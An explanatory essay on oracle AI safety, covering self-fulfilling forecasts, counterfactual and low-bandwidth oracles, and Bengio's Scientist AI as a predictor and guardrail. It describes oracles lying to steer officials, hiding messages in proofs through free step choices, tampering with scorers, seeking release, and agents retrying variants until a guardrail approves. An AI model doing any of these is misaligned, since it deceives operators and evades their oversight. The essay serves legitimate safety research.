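Retraining can push a forecaster towards one outcome by accident. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) offers a way to answer the separate question of whether a forecaster would have an incentive to influence the outcome.

A causal influence diagram represents a system's decision, its reward and the relevant facts about the world as points joined by arrows. An arrow means that one thing causally influences another, except that arrows into the decision show what the system knows when it decides. For a system that answers questions, the central chain is

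question → answer → state of the world → reward.

Further arrows run from the question and the answer straight to the reward, because somebody has to compare the answer with what happened.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a system making a single decision can have an incentive to influence a fact only if a path of arrows leads from that fact to the reward. They first delete any arrow that carries information the system has no use for. In the chain above, the state of the world leads to the reward, so the incentive is possible. An arrow also leads from the answer to the state of the world, so the system can influence the world through its answer. In their example, a respected system predicts that a company will go bankrupt within a week. Investors lose confidence, the company fails and the system receives its reward for a correct prediction.

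A weather model trained on old measurements has no means of making its answers come true, because they can't affect weather that has already been measured. For oracles whose answers can affect the outcome, one proposed remedy is the counterfactual oracle, which never has both the means to influence the outcome and an incentive to do so on the same occasion.

The theorem shows whether a diagram permits an incentive, but not how strong that incentive is. A forecast with three readers has the same diagram as one with three million. The method also treats the system as maximising its reward, although many systems receive no reward after training. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, reply that a trained system still acts as if it were optimising the reward it had in training. On their account, a system trained on labels that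 its answers could not affect will keep answering as if its answers affected nothing.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists several ways a forecaster could come to exploit its influence even though nobody trained it to. It might search among possible forecasts for the one with the highest expected score. Competition between companies might favour forecasters whose predictions came true, for whatever reason. Or a model trained only on historical data might later be used in a setting where it detects that its answers affect events.

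Hudson's last case is hard to rule out from the training data. A system that predicts what will happen regardless of its forecast and a system that picks the highest-scoring forecast give the same answers on old data, and differ only when people can act on the forecast.

### Why accuracy can reward exaggeration

A proper scoring rule is a reward formula under which a forecaster does best by reporting its true expectation. Squared error has this property, as long as the forecast cannot affect the event. If *p* is the forecast and *q* the true probability, then

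expected squared error = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first part measures how wrong the forecast is, and the second measures how unpredictable the event is. A weather forecaster can't affect the second part, so she minimizes the first by reporting *q*. But if publishing *p* changes *q*, a forecaster can also reduce the error by making the event more predictable.

Perdomo and colleagues analyse a biased coin whose bias depends on the forecast. To put illustrative numbers into their formula, let the true probability of heads be

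q = 0.6 + 0.3(p − 0.5).

The self-confirming forecast is about 64 per cent, with an expected squared error of 0.230. A forecast of 75 per cent is false, since it raises the true probability only to 67.5 per cent. Yet its expected error is lower, at 0.225, because it makes the coin easier to predict, so an honest forecaster scores slightly worse.

The same problem arises in the bank run, where more is at stake. The forecast with the highest quadratic score is 100 per cent, rather than 10 or 90 per cent. It makes a run 94.6 per cent likely and earns a score of 0.892. An oracle that maximised its score would therefore announce that the bank was certain to fail. This would slightly overstate the risk, and the bank would very probably fail.

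Oesterheld and colleagues prove that examples like these are typical. For every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations where exactly one forecast is self-confirming and some other forecast scores better. Suppose people's reactions change smoothly with the forecast, and the pattern of those reactions is drawn at random from a reasonably spread-out range of possibilities. Then there is zero probability that a best-scoring forecast strictly between the extremes is also self-confirming.

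With squared error and a yes-or-no question, the best-scoring forecast p differs from the true probability by at most L·|p − ½|, where L is the greatest rate at which the true probability responds to the forecast. A forecast with little influence can therefore be only slightly exaggerated. For the coin, the limit is 0.3 × 0.25, or 7.5 percentage points, which is exactly the size of the exaggeration. In simulations with five possible outcomes and 948 randomly generated reactions, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the truth was 0.10, where 0 would be perfect honesty. The reactions were all linear, so this result is weak evidence about real markets.

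For yes-or-no questions, a cleverer scoring rule can almost remove the problem. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, constructed a class of rules that avoids manipulation in his model. Oesterheld and colleagues later showed that if designers know an upper limit on the forecast's influence, some rule will keep the error as small as they like. But any such rule has to reward accuracy enormously more at some probabilities than at others. They compare it to paying a human expert millions of dollars for precision near two thirds and a few cents near one half. An AI trained this way might forecast badly at probabilities where accuracy earned little reward.

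Even then, the rule would favour either the highest or the lowest self-confirming forecast, so it would still determine what happens to the bank. The approach fails when there are three or more possible outcomes, as there are for many questions people would want to ask an oracle, because no proper scoring rule can push the error below a certain level. When the forecast has little influence on the outcome, that level is at least proportional to the influence.

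Oesterheld and colleagues think it would probably be safer to train the forecaster by adjusting its forecast while treating the outcome as fixed, as retraining does. When this training converges, the forecasts are honest, and the system has not chosen among self-confirming forecasts to improve its own score. But the training doesn't control which self-confirming forecast the system gives, so they suggest using such a system only where just one exists and it is desirable.

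### Forecasts that depend on a decision

Another approach is to ask what would happen under each possible response to the forecast. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, consider a government that imposes social distancing whenever the forecast probability of a large number of Covid-19 cases is above 50%. In their simplified version, distancing always works, and cases always soar without it. No single forecast can be right, because a high one leads the government to impose distancing, which prevents the cases, while a low one leads to no distancing, so cases soar. But the forecaster can give two answers, "few cases with distancing" and "many without", and both are correct whatever the government does.

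Boeken and colleagues prove that, if we know only which things influence which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist exactly when the condition accounts for every link between the forecast and the outcome. In the epidemic example, the guarantee would fail if the headline also frightened people into staying at home. Finding such a condition for a share price looks hopeless, because the forecast acts through the separate decisions of thousands of traders.

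Even when a correct forecast exists, an oracle may have no reason to give it. Suppose an official will fund whichever of two projects has the higher forecast chance of success. Project A would succeed half the time and project B a quarter of the time. If the oracle is honest, she funds A, and its expected squared error is 0.25. If it tells her that A has only a 20 per cent chance, she funds B, and its expected error falls to about 0.19, because B's failure is easier to predict. Nobody discovers the lie, since nobody tries A. The oracle benefits from this lie on a single question, whereas an oracle that misleads an official to get better hardware needs many later questions to benefit.

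Boeken and colleagues show that ordinary scoring rules cannot prevent this in general, and they offer two alternatives. One is to reward the oracle mainly for how well the chosen project turns out, with a small bonus for accuracy. The designers then need a numerical measure of what the official wants and a minimum gap in value between her options. This gives the oracle a stake in the outcome, even though its appeal was that it only answered questions.

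Their other alternative is to estimate the unpredictable part of the error, q(1 − q), and subtract it, so that the oracle gains nothing by steering people towards predictable events. For yes-or-no outcomes, this method needs at least two observed results for each option that people take, all under the same forecast. A government with hundreds of similar projects might collect enough results, but this isn't possible for a one-off event such as the failure of a particular bank. The method also doesn't penalize the oracle for lying about an option that nobody tries.

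Hudson's solution is to have two or more forecasters compete. Each receives its own accuracy score minus the average score of its rivals. If one steers the official towards project B, all their scores rise together and it gains no advantage. If one understates the figure for project A, a rival can report the true 50 per cent, get A funded and beat it on accuracy. Hudson proves that when no forecaster can do better by changing its report alone, the official chooses the project she would prefer if she knew the truth. In his toy experiments, models trained to compete did not learn to steer, and competition also removed steering that models had already learned.

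The proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. Its main version also requires the official to act on the most favourable forecast she receives for each project. Hudson concedes that this may be hard to stick to when the forecasters disagree, since it means ignoring half of what they told her.

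## Designs that remove the reason or the means to manipulate

Hudson's competing forecasters can still affect the events they forecast, but the scoring stops them from gaining by it. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose two other designs. They deliberately make the pessimistic assumption that at least one possible output, *e*, would lead people to release the oracle, and that release would earn it the highest possible reward. A capable oracle that maximised its reward would then choose *e*. Their counterfactual oracle could still output *e* but would gain nothing by doing so, while their low-bandwidth oracle has to pick from a list that leaves *e* out.

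### Rewarding only the answers nobody reads

The counterfactual oracle handles a question in five steps:

1. The operators ask for the value of some quantity F that they will be able to measure later, such as a company's profit next year.
2. The oracle produces an answer *o*, which stays in storage where nobody can see it.
3. A random draw determines whether an erasure event E occurs. Suppose the chance is 1 per cent.
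4. If E does not occur, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then read the answer.
5. If E occurs, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits for the true value of F, compares it with *o* and gives the oracle its score.

The reward is therefore

R = I_E · S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 if the erasure event occurs and 0 otherwise, and S is a proper scoring rule such as minus the squared error, −(F − o)².

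Answers that people read add nothing to the expected reward, so only the erased ones count. If *m* is the expectation of F given E, then

expected reward = −P(E) · [(m − o)² + Var(F | E)].

Nobody reads the answer when E occurs, so neither *m* nor the variance depends on *o*. The oracle can only reduce the first term, which is zero when *o* = *m*. Its best answer is therefore the expectation of F given E, which is what one should expect if nobody sees the forecast. Unlike an ordinary forecaster, it can't improve its score by making events more predictable.

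Everitt and colleagues reach the same conclusion with their diagrams. When people read the answer, the reward is fixed at zero, so no arrows lead into the reward and the oracle has no incentive to influence the world. When the machine scores the answer, the oracle has that incentive again, but the diagram has no arrow from the answer to the world, so the answer cannot influence the world.

The method also works for questions with several possible outcomes. The oracle can name one outcome and give it a probability *o*. It then scores 2*o* − *o*² if the outcome happens and −*o*² if it doesn't. The oracle does best by naming the most likely outcome and reporting its true probability. For example, naming an outcome with a 60 per cent chance and reporting that probability scores 0.36 on average, compared with 0.16 for an honest report on a 40 per cent outcome.

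### The 26 companies again

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design on their 26 fictional companies, whose undisturbed profits run from 25 down to 0. The oracle was a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. It predicted each company's profit from its name and learned only from erasure events. Its average squared error fell to zero on unread answers. On published answers it stayed above zero, because investors and consumers reacted to the forecast as in the linear profit model. Even a perfect forecast of every undisturbed profit would have an average squared error of about 19 on those answers.

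That remaining error is not a defect, because the network predicts what would have happened without its forecast. Its forecasts also don't drift up to the self-confirming values, whereas those of a network retrained on published results would. But the experiment is weak evidence about manipulation, because a network this simple could only fit the numbers it saw, and the result follows from the arithmetic of the profit model. It gives little indication of how a system capable of planning would behave.

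In the example, the design doesn't stop published forecasts from raising profits, though the oracle has no reason to prefer one influence to another. A lender who needs to know what a company will actually make also gets the wrong number.

### What erasure costs

At a 1 per cent erasure rate, 1,000 questions yield about 10 scored answers, so the operators would have to ask about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scored answers. If each question was about next year's profits, each score would take a year to arrive. Raising the rate to 10 per cent gives ten times as many scores but leaves one question in ten unanswered.

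The operators can get more scored answers from the same number of draws by asking several questions at once and adding up the scores. If about ten of every 1,000 draws are scored, asking 20 questions per draw yields about 200 scored answers. These still come from only ten occasions, so if all ten fell in quiet years, the oracle would learn little about crises.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano is less worried about practicality. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, he describes a closely related method in which people label a random subset of cases after the system has answered them. If the system can't predict which cases they will pick, there can be no noticeable difference between the training cases and the rest, so a system that behaves well on the training cases must behave well on the others. He expects that most practical settings won't need the full method, and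 suggests that a sophisticated learner would not need an impractical amount of labelled data.

This is an advantage over training a system once and hoping that the world stays the same. But the guarantee concerns what the system does, and the 26 companies show that accuracy doesn't carry over when reading the answer changes the facts. A sample can also miss rare events. If one answer in a thousand were dangerous, ten random checks would have about a 1 per cent chance of catching one.

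Erasure also requires discipline from the operators. Suppose a hospital asks how many beds it will need in an epidemic, and the draw erases the answer. The staff must not look at the answer or ask a second oracle, though their motive to do so would be strongest when the question mattered most. Armstrong and O'Rourke explain that asking a second oracle is a problem because the first might anticipate it. The first oracle's best answer would then be a forecast for a world where people had read the second oracle's answer.

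The automatic scorer must also have an outcome to measure. "Will this treatment work?" is a useful question only if somebody gives the treatment when the answer goes unread. The design therefore rules out questions that nobody will ever settle and long conversations to clarify what a question means.

A counterfactual oracle can still help with hard problems if the operators ask what people would have achieved on their own. In *Contest* (2019), Armstrong offered $1,000 in prizes for good questions. *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest* (2020) gives the award for the counterfactual oracle to Wei Dai, a writer on LessWrong, for suggestions of this kind. In one, the oracle predicts the most highly rated posts on an AI research forum over some future period. If the draw erases the prediction, a program compares it with the posts people wrote. Otherwise, researchers can read something close to their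 own future work before doing it.

Commenters asked what would happen if another AI had written some of those posts to manipulate people, since the oracle would faithfully predict the manipulative text. Dai suggested using a private forum, which helps if its members stay trustworthy for the whole period. Another worry was that people in the erased world might keep consulting oracles, creating a chain of predictions. A hostile message could then travel back through several forecasts from a date far beyond the range of any one of them. One proposed fix is to stop using such oracles for N days whenever a draw erases an N-day forecast, with insurance to cover the lost business. That breaks the chain but doesn't protect against a hostile system that arises within the N days.

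### Objections to the counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke call both of their designs "safe and useful". In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019), Dai thinks this "seems wrong or misleading", because a system might satisfy the formula on paper and still be dangerous.

Some objections have fairly good answers. One, raised in the discussion of Michaël Trazzi's *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles* (2019), is that the zeros would confuse training. At a 1 per cent erasure rate, a system would receive a zero for 99 of every 100 answers, however good they were. A commenter proposed skipping the training step whenever people read the answer, and Trazzi agreed that this would solve the problem. The network in the experiment with the 26 companies already learned this way.

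Trazzi also worried that an untrained oracle trying outputs at random might produce a message that persuaded its readers to release it. The reply, which seems right, was that the chance is infinitesimal unless such messages are unusually common among the outputs the oracle tries, and that the reward does not encourage them. The operators could also eliminate most of the random outputs by training the system on old data before anyone reads its answers.

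Securing the scorer is harder. Alex Turner objected that the scorer is a physical machine, so the oracle might tamper with it, and that protecting it raises the same difficulties as confinement. Dai replied that the scorer could be a very simple machine that keeps the answer in a memory buffer and measures how far the answer is from a result that somebody had recorded independently.

But Dai then found a problem with his own reply. One system might try to minimise the true distance between its answer and the recorded result, while another tries to minimise the number the scorer displays. Both behave identically in training unless one of them tampers with the scorer, so training can't favour one over the other. Even the first system could improve its score by changing the recorded result, if it found a way. The operators would need a system that acts as though it had no influence on that result,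 even when it does. Dai called this "a rather unnatural kind of agent" and added a note to his post saying that he had changed his mind about the safety of the scorer. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* describes a similar problem for systems trained on historical records, which may go on to predict either the real world or a counterfactual one.

The design also assumes that the oracle's goals cover only its current question. An oracle with goals that extended to later questions might try to help its successors, since an almost identical system will probably face a similar question tomorrow. Commenters replied that most training methods in common use reward performance within a single episode. Others thought that training might still produce a system with longer-term goals, if such systems were simpler or easier to find. Nobody in these discussions had an experiment that could settle the matter.

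Finally, the design may fail when several people use it. Suppose two newspapers each run a counterfactual oracle, with separate 1 per cent draws, and both forecast the profit of the company that would make 6 if undisturbed. When one forecast goes unread, the public almost always still reads the other. If the public reacts to that one in full, each oracle is trained on the profit that follows the other's forecast. Both forecasts then rise during training to about 10.4, nearly the self-confirming 10.5 that the design was supposed to avoid. The newspapers could prevent this by sharing a single draw, so that both forecasts went unread together, but competing banks would probably find that difficult to arrange.

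### A fixed list of answers

A low-bandwidth oracle can only choose from a list of permitted answers, which its operators draw up before asking a question. They leave out any answer that might lead to the oracle's release. People always read the oracle's answers, so it still has a reason to influence them, but the list removes most of its means of doing so. The shortest useful list is "yes" and "no". For a more general list, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and permitting only shorter ones, but they offer no method for estimating it.

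The oracle's reward must depend on a single question and answer. Otherwise it might give a series of answers that are harmless separately but dangerous together.

The list defines only part of the question, and the reward defines the rest. If L is a list of companies and the operators want to know whose shares will do best next week, they could use the ranking reward

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1),

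where |L| is the number of companies and r(o) is the final rank of the one the oracle named. With five companies, naming the winner earns 1, naming the company that comes third earns 0.5, and naming the last earns 0.

This reward doesn't quite match the question. Suppose two of the five companies are suing each other, and each is equally likely to win. The winner will finish first and the loser last, while a third company is certain to finish second. Naming either litigant earns 0.5 on average, but naming the third company earns 0.75, so the oracle will name the third company even though it has no chance of finishing first. A cautious investor may be happy with that answer, though she asked which company would do best.

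The oracle could also make its answer come true, because people hear it and may act on it. The best questions are therefore those whose correct answer doesn't depend on whether people hear it. The next best are those Armstrong and O'Rourke call "top answer preserving", where the answer with the highest expected reward is the same as if the oracle had stayed silent.

For example, suppose three shares would rise by 8, 5 and 1 per cent if the oracle said nothing. If naming a share adds 2 points to its rise, the second share reaches only 7, so the first is still the only correct answer. If naming a share adds 4 points, the second reaches 9, which is more than the first share's 8. The oracle would then be right if it named either of them, and its choice would determine which rose more. Operators who don't know how strongly investors will react can't tell which case they are in.

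An answer chosen from a list of *n* carries at most log₂ *n* bits. If the operators trust messages of up to 5 bits, they can permit 32 answers. A question with 1,024 possible answers needs 10 bits, and they might try to get 5 bits from each of two oracles. This is safe if they can check and reward the first half of the answer before asking for the second. If they can only judge the two halves together, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message, and both would gain from the release that followed.

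The design works best when people can easily list the options but can't afford to test them all. *Contest* gives the example of a funder choosing among a million research projects. The oracle names one, the funder picks another at random and pays for both, and the oracle is rewarded if she judges after a year that its choice did better. Naming one project out of a million conveys only about 20 bits, and she pays for two projects instead of a million. Because the reward depends on her opinion, it may favour projects that impress her over those that succeed, but the oracle can influence her opinion only by choosing a project from the list.

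The design works only when the user can list the possible answers, so it can't be used to ask how to cure a disease or why a plan would fail. The term "low bandwidth" can also cover answers that carry quite a lot of information. One contest entry proposed asking the oracle where on Earth police should look for evidence of the most serious crime being planned or committed. Identifying one square metre of the planet's surface takes about 49 bits, enough for six characters of ordinary text. Six characters are unlikely to persuade anyone of anything, but a wrong answer could send the police to an innocent person's house.

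The deeper weakness is that a short answer can have large effects. A one-bit "yes" could lead an official to order an attack. Another entry in the contest would have the oracle choose the best course of action from a list that people had written, and would reward it based on how well things turned out. A commenter pointed out that one of the plans might stop a hostile AI that would otherwise take over and give the oracle its maximum reward. The oracle would then have reason to recommend a different plan. Every plan on the list would look harmless, and the harm would come from people not carrying out the one that would have stopped the hostile AI.

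### Predictions and problems

Both designs therefore depend on the choice of question. A prediction, such as next year's share price, can change the outcome it describes. This doesn't happen with problems such as finding the prime factors of a large number, because the factors stay correct whoever hears them. Anybody can also check them by multiplication.

But solutions can be long, which gives an oracle more room to manipulate its reader. One contest entrant proposed asking for mathematical proofs and checking them by machine, assuming that a correct formal proof can't contain hidden messages. Armstrong replied that he could easily hide a message in one by adding unnecessary lemmas and steps. A writer who makes 100 free choices between two equally valid steps can encode 100 bits, or about twelve characters.

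An oracle asked for prime factors has no such freedom if it must list them in increasing order. For proofs, commenters suggested accepting only the shortest one, or fixing an order of preference among all valid steps. Either rule would remove most of the free choices, but proving that no shorter proof exists is usually far harder than finding a proof. A more practical option is to keep the solution away from people. One entrant suggested asking an oracle to recover the forgotten password of a Bitcoin wallet. A program would paste the password in automatically, which would show whether it opens the wallet without anyone having to read it.

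Few valuable questions have answers that are easy to check in advance, but people can at least prefer questions where a mistake is reversible. A hospital that tries a new rota for a week can go back to the old one, but nobody can recall an engineered organism from the wild. Narrow questions also help, because operators are more likely to notice when an answer contains something they didn't ask for. All these restrictions exclude work that customers would pay for, so an oracle's owners have a commercial reason to relax them.

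### Oracles for one subject

Developers can also restrict the system itself to one subject. Sarma and Hay's *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) uses the term "domain-specific oracle" for a component that a larger AI system consults about one kind of task. It treats computer algebra systems such as Mathematica, which solve equations and work out integrals, as primitive oracles for mathematics.

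An interactive theorem prover helps a person build a proof from a fixed set of axioms and checks every step. This makes it slower to use than pencil and paper, so people mostly reserve it for hardware and software where a mistake would have serious consequences. Computer algebra systems are far more convenient but don't give the same assurance that an answer is correct. Sarma and Hay want researchers to combine the two, so that a machine could compute an answer quickly and also prove it. They say such a system might also help to verify other parts of an AI.

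A theorem prover needs no information about its users, and its answers are true or false whatever anyone does with them. It therefore avoids most of the problems with forecasts, but it can answer almost none of the questions that officials and patients have. Even within its subject, it can prove only the statement it is given. If a hospital's engineers prove that their drug pump meets a specification with the wrong maximum dose, the pump is dangerous even though the proof is valid.

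Sarma and Hay also warn that a narrow oracle can become risky as part of a larger system. A flaw in a computer algebra system does limited damage while mathematicians use it for mathematics. If a more general AI uses the same system, it might exploit the flaw to give its users answers that they can't easily verify. Making the algebra system more reliable would remove one weakness that the larger system could exploit, but would not restrict that system to mathematics.

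## Scientist AI, a predictor built to have no goals

A theorem prover is safe partly because it has no information about people. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes an oracle that would understand the world in general, including people, without preferring any outcome to any other. The paper calls it Scientist AI, after an idealised scientist who tries to understand the world rather than change it. Yoshua Bengio, the lead author, is a computer scientist in Montreal and one of the most cited researchers in AI. He and his co-authors think companies are taking a grave risk by building ever more capable agents, and they hope Scientist AI could provide many of the benefits of those agents.

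### Averaging over theories

The system has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the available data, in the form of statements about what causes what. An inference machine then takes a question X and a possible answer Y, and outputs the probability that Y is true.

No single theory settles the answer. Each theory T has a weight that depends on how well it explains the data D and on how short it is:

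P(T | D) ∝ P(D | T) · 2^(−length of T in bits).

Every extra bit in a theory's description halves its weight. The inference machine then averages over the theories:

P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(T | D) · P(Y | X, T).

As an invented example, suppose a water company asks whether a new disinfectant will poison anyone. On theory A, the chemical breaks down in the pipes, and the probability of harm is 0.01. On theory B, it dissolves lead from old pipes, and the probability is 0.5. Theory A is two bits shorter, which makes it four times as probable before anyone looks at the data, but theory B makes the data about 1.7 times as likely. Theory A therefore ends up with a weight of 0.7 and theory B with 0.3. The probability of harm is

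0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.157.

A system that kept only the better theory would report a risk of 1 per cent, and the company would probably go ahead. Bengio and colleagues say ordinary training often produces such systems. When several explanations fit the data equally well, training does not penalise a network for putting all its confidence in one of them.

The averaging helps only if the world model has found the dangerous theory. If it never generates theory B, the answer goes back to 0.01. A dangerous theory with a very small weight also barely changes the answer. At a weight of 0.01, theory B would raise it only to about 0.015.

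For most real questions there are far too many theories and unstated circumstances to average over exactly, so the inference machine is a neural network that approximates the average. It can train on examples that the world model generates. Bengio and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, whose rules fit on a page although playing it well takes a large network. A computer with the rules can generate as many practice games as needed.

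The design also separates what people write from what is true. If a document claims X, the system records only that somebody wrote X. It treats the truth of X as one possible reason they wrote it, and a wish to sell something as another. Users can then ask whether X is true, rather than what a person would say about it. The training doesn't use anyone's approval, so it doesn't reward the kind of flattery that chatbots can learn from user ratings.

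### What "non-agentic" means

Bengio and colleagues break agency down into intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness, each a matter of degree. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but can't move, has none, however intelligent they are. Goal-directedness is a preference for one outcome over another, all else being equal, such as a chess program's preference for winning over losing. A classifier that only learns to match its data has no such preference, but it acquires one if its designers artificially give one class twice the weight of another.

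Bengio and colleagues count an entity as agentic only if it has intelligence, the ability to act, and goals. They claim that an AI also needs all three to escape human control in the ways they fear, so removing any one should prevent most of the danger. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence, but its only action would be to output a probability, and it would have no preferences about outcomes. In Karnofsky's terms, it would be a tool as well as an oracle.

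The classifier example shows how easily software can acquire a preference. A hospital may reasonably want its software to treat a missed tumour as worse than a false alarm. By this definition, adjusting the software that way makes it goal-directed, though it poses little danger. With Scientist AI, the hospital would instead lower the probability threshold at which it orders a scan, without changing the software's estimate.

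### Why agency might not emerge

Bengio and colleagues accept that an oracle's answers affect the world through the people who read them. They grant that an oracle that maximised its long-term accuracy might try to make the world more predictable, and that even a pure predictor might be able to choose among several self-fulfilling answers. They give several reasons for expecting their system to do neither, but say more research is needed.

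The proposal's best argument is that training does not affect the world, because the data and objective are fixed and only the system's own parameters change. A weather model trained on old measurements is protected in the same way. This removes the reward for influence that the search argument relies on. Hudson worried that an honest predictor and a manipulative one could give identical answers on historical data. Scientist AI's training would partly address this by also covering questions about hypothetical and future events, which the two predictors should answer differently.

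Another reason is that, with two exceptions, every question has exactly one correct probability, which leaves the system no room to choose its answer. The first exception is a question with an impossible premise. The probability of Y given X is the probability of both divided by the probability of X, so if X is impossible, the formula gives zero divided by zero and any answer fits. The operators would have to reject such questions. The second exception is the self-fulfilling forecast.

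LawZero, a non-profit research organisation that Bengio founded in 2025, has since worked out a way to handle these forecasts. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) makes the published number part of the question. In the earlier bank example, the question becomes how likely a run is if the newspaper prints 30 per cent, and the only correct answer is 24.6 per cent. A separate program then looks for numbers that would still be right after publication, and finds 10, 60 and 90 per cent. It picks one using written criteria that people can inspect.

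This is an improvement on a network that outputs 90 for reasons nobody can see, but whoever writes the criteria helps decide whether the bank survives. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) offers a different remedy, in which the oracle answers with a set of values instead of picking one.

Users could also ask what would happen if nobody saw the answer. This resembles the counterfactual oracle, but the assumption is written into the question, so users don't lose any answers to erasure. However, they also don't get the measured results that erasures supplied from occasions when nobody had read the answer, so they depend on the system's reasoning about a hypothetical world.

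The system would keep no memory between questions, so the same question would always get the same answer. This would make it hard for the system to carry out a plan across many conversations. Bengio and colleagues point out that a hidden agent might still work out its situation from the wording of a question, and they suggest leaving out any reference to the AI itself. That restriction would make it harder for an official to get advice on regulating AI.

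Finally, they argue that a hidden agenda would be a disadvantage. Adding just 10 bits of "agentic instructions" to a theory would divide its prior weight by 1,024, and an elaborate agenda would take many more bits. Planning a takeover would also use computing power that the network needs for its predictions, making them less accurate.

This is the weakest part of the reply. To predict people, the world model must already contain good descriptions of how they scheme, so adding a schemer to a theory may take few extra bits. The penalty also applies to the theories, not directly to the neural network that computes the answers, where an unwanted goal might form. The point about computing power gets weaker as the network gets more of it, although Bengio and colleagues say elsewhere that more computing power should make the system safer.

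### When training falls short of the ideal

That claim about computing power rests on the result that a network would output exactly the right probabilities if its training reached the best possible score. More computation brings a network closer to that limit, but no real network reaches it.

Bengio and colleagues compare the search for good theories to mapping mountains with only an altimeter. A climber can measure the height of any spot she visits, but she may miss a whole mountain unless she visits every spot, and her map won't show that it is missing. To reduce the risk from missing a good theory, they would give the system every theory that human scientists have already proposed and widen its safety margins where the network is unsure. They also say that researchers have so far used these training methods only for fairly short theories in particular fields.

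The 2026 paper tries to show that the system would be safe even before training is complete. Bengio and colleagues group all the predictors that training could produce by their loss, which measures how far each is from the ideal. Their main theorem is then

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C · R.

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of loss before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply such a share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

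They expect R to be tiny because the disasters they have in mind take many steps. A predictor would have to understate the danger on a long series of questions, and its errors would have to fit together. As a hypothetical example, if a plot needed 20 false reassurances and a faulty predictor gave each one independently with a probability of one in ten, it would give all 20 once in 10^20 cases.

They expect C to be modest because the training is "consequence-invariant", meaning that it doesn't favour a predictor for the effects of its answers. They illustrate this with a number that moves up or down one step at a time. Any forecast of an upward step between 25 and 75 per cent comes true, so a forecaster could steer the number. If the situation looks the same with up and down swapped, a consequence-invariant predictor that gives 70 per cent for an upward step at −5 must give 30 per cent at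 +5. It therefore can't drive the number to +10 from both positions, since it would have to favour upward steps at both. It could still drive the number to zero, because swapping up and down leaves zero in place. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They also expect real predictors to break the symmetry through ordinary errors, so they require it only of the training process.

The theorem reduces the problem to two numbers without giving a value for either. Bengio and colleagues argue that both are small, but rarity before training proves little on its own. Networks that play good chess are also extremely rare before training, and training finds them because the score rewards good play. A score for accurate prediction doesn't reward disaster directly, but it does reward skill at modelling people who deceive. If that skill tended to come with a habit of deceiving, C could be enormous.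 Researchers would need to examine trained systems to find out whether it does.

The theorem also doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, interactions between several predictors, or the safety of agents that people build around a predictor. Designers must specify in advance which harmful event they want to avoid. Bengio and colleagues say a specification that could withstand strong optimisation would arguably be enough to solve the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI aim at what people intend. They think their own method can work with an imperfect specification.

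### How to make an agent out of predictions

Even a perfect predictor would be easy to turn into an agent. A short program could ask it, for every available action, how likely the user's goal is if somebody takes that action, and then carry out

next action = argmax P(goal | action, everything observed so far).

The program would add the result to its observations and ask again. A speculator could use such a program to test 1,000 possible rumours about a company, spread the one most likely to double its share price, and adjust the next rumour to the market's reaction. The predictor would answer every question honestly and have no goals at any stage. The speculator and the program would supply the goal, the memory and the actions.

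The 2025 proposal openly describes this kind of conversion. Bengio and colleagues would have a second copy of the system check questions and answers for danger. They say technical measures alone can't solve the problem, and they also call for tight security, laws and international treaties. Their arguments that no agency will emerge inside the predictor don't rule out such a conversion, even if they are all correct.

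### Uses in science, as a guardrail and in AI safety

Bengio and colleagues want the system's first use to be helping scientists. It would suggest the experiments that best distinguish between its theories, and people would carry them out and add the results to the data. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the uncertainty about the disinfectant is 0.88 bits. If theory B guarantees lead in the water of an old house and theory A rules it out, one measurement there removes all the uncertainty. A measurement in a house with plastic pipes removes none, because neither theory predicts lead there. This supports their claim that choosing experiments doesn't require an agent. The most informative experiment may be dangerous or unethical, so they would screen the suggestions before anyone followed them.

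The second use is as a guardrail, a check on what another AI proposes to do. It works in three steps:

1. The world model generates plausible interpretations of a safety rule.
2. The inference machine estimates the probability that the proposed action would violate at least one of them.
3. If that probability is above a set threshold, the guardrail blocks the action.

*AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The predictor forecasts the consequences, and other software compares the forecasts with fixed safety limits before letting the agent go ahead.

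The oracle is now part of a system that acts. If the forecast risk is low enough, the system applies the patch without anyone reading the forecast. Bengio and colleagues say that the whole system may be agentic even if the predictor is not. They accept this because they expect people to build agents anyway. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) likewise predicts that economic pressure will favour autonomous systems over oracles.

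An agent can also try repeatedly to get a harmful action past a guardrail. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves one in 1,000 harmful actions, and the agent can submit 5,000 variants. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one variant gets through is over 99 per cent. A single wrong approval might be enough if the action is, for example, releasing a pathogen. The 2026 theorem offers little assurance here, because it concerns harms that need many coordinated errors or very large ones.

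*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) raises a dilemma. A filter can't reliably block every harmful request to an AI more powerful than the filter. Bengio and colleagues therefore require the guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it guards, but then it is unclear why anyone would use the untrusted AI at all.

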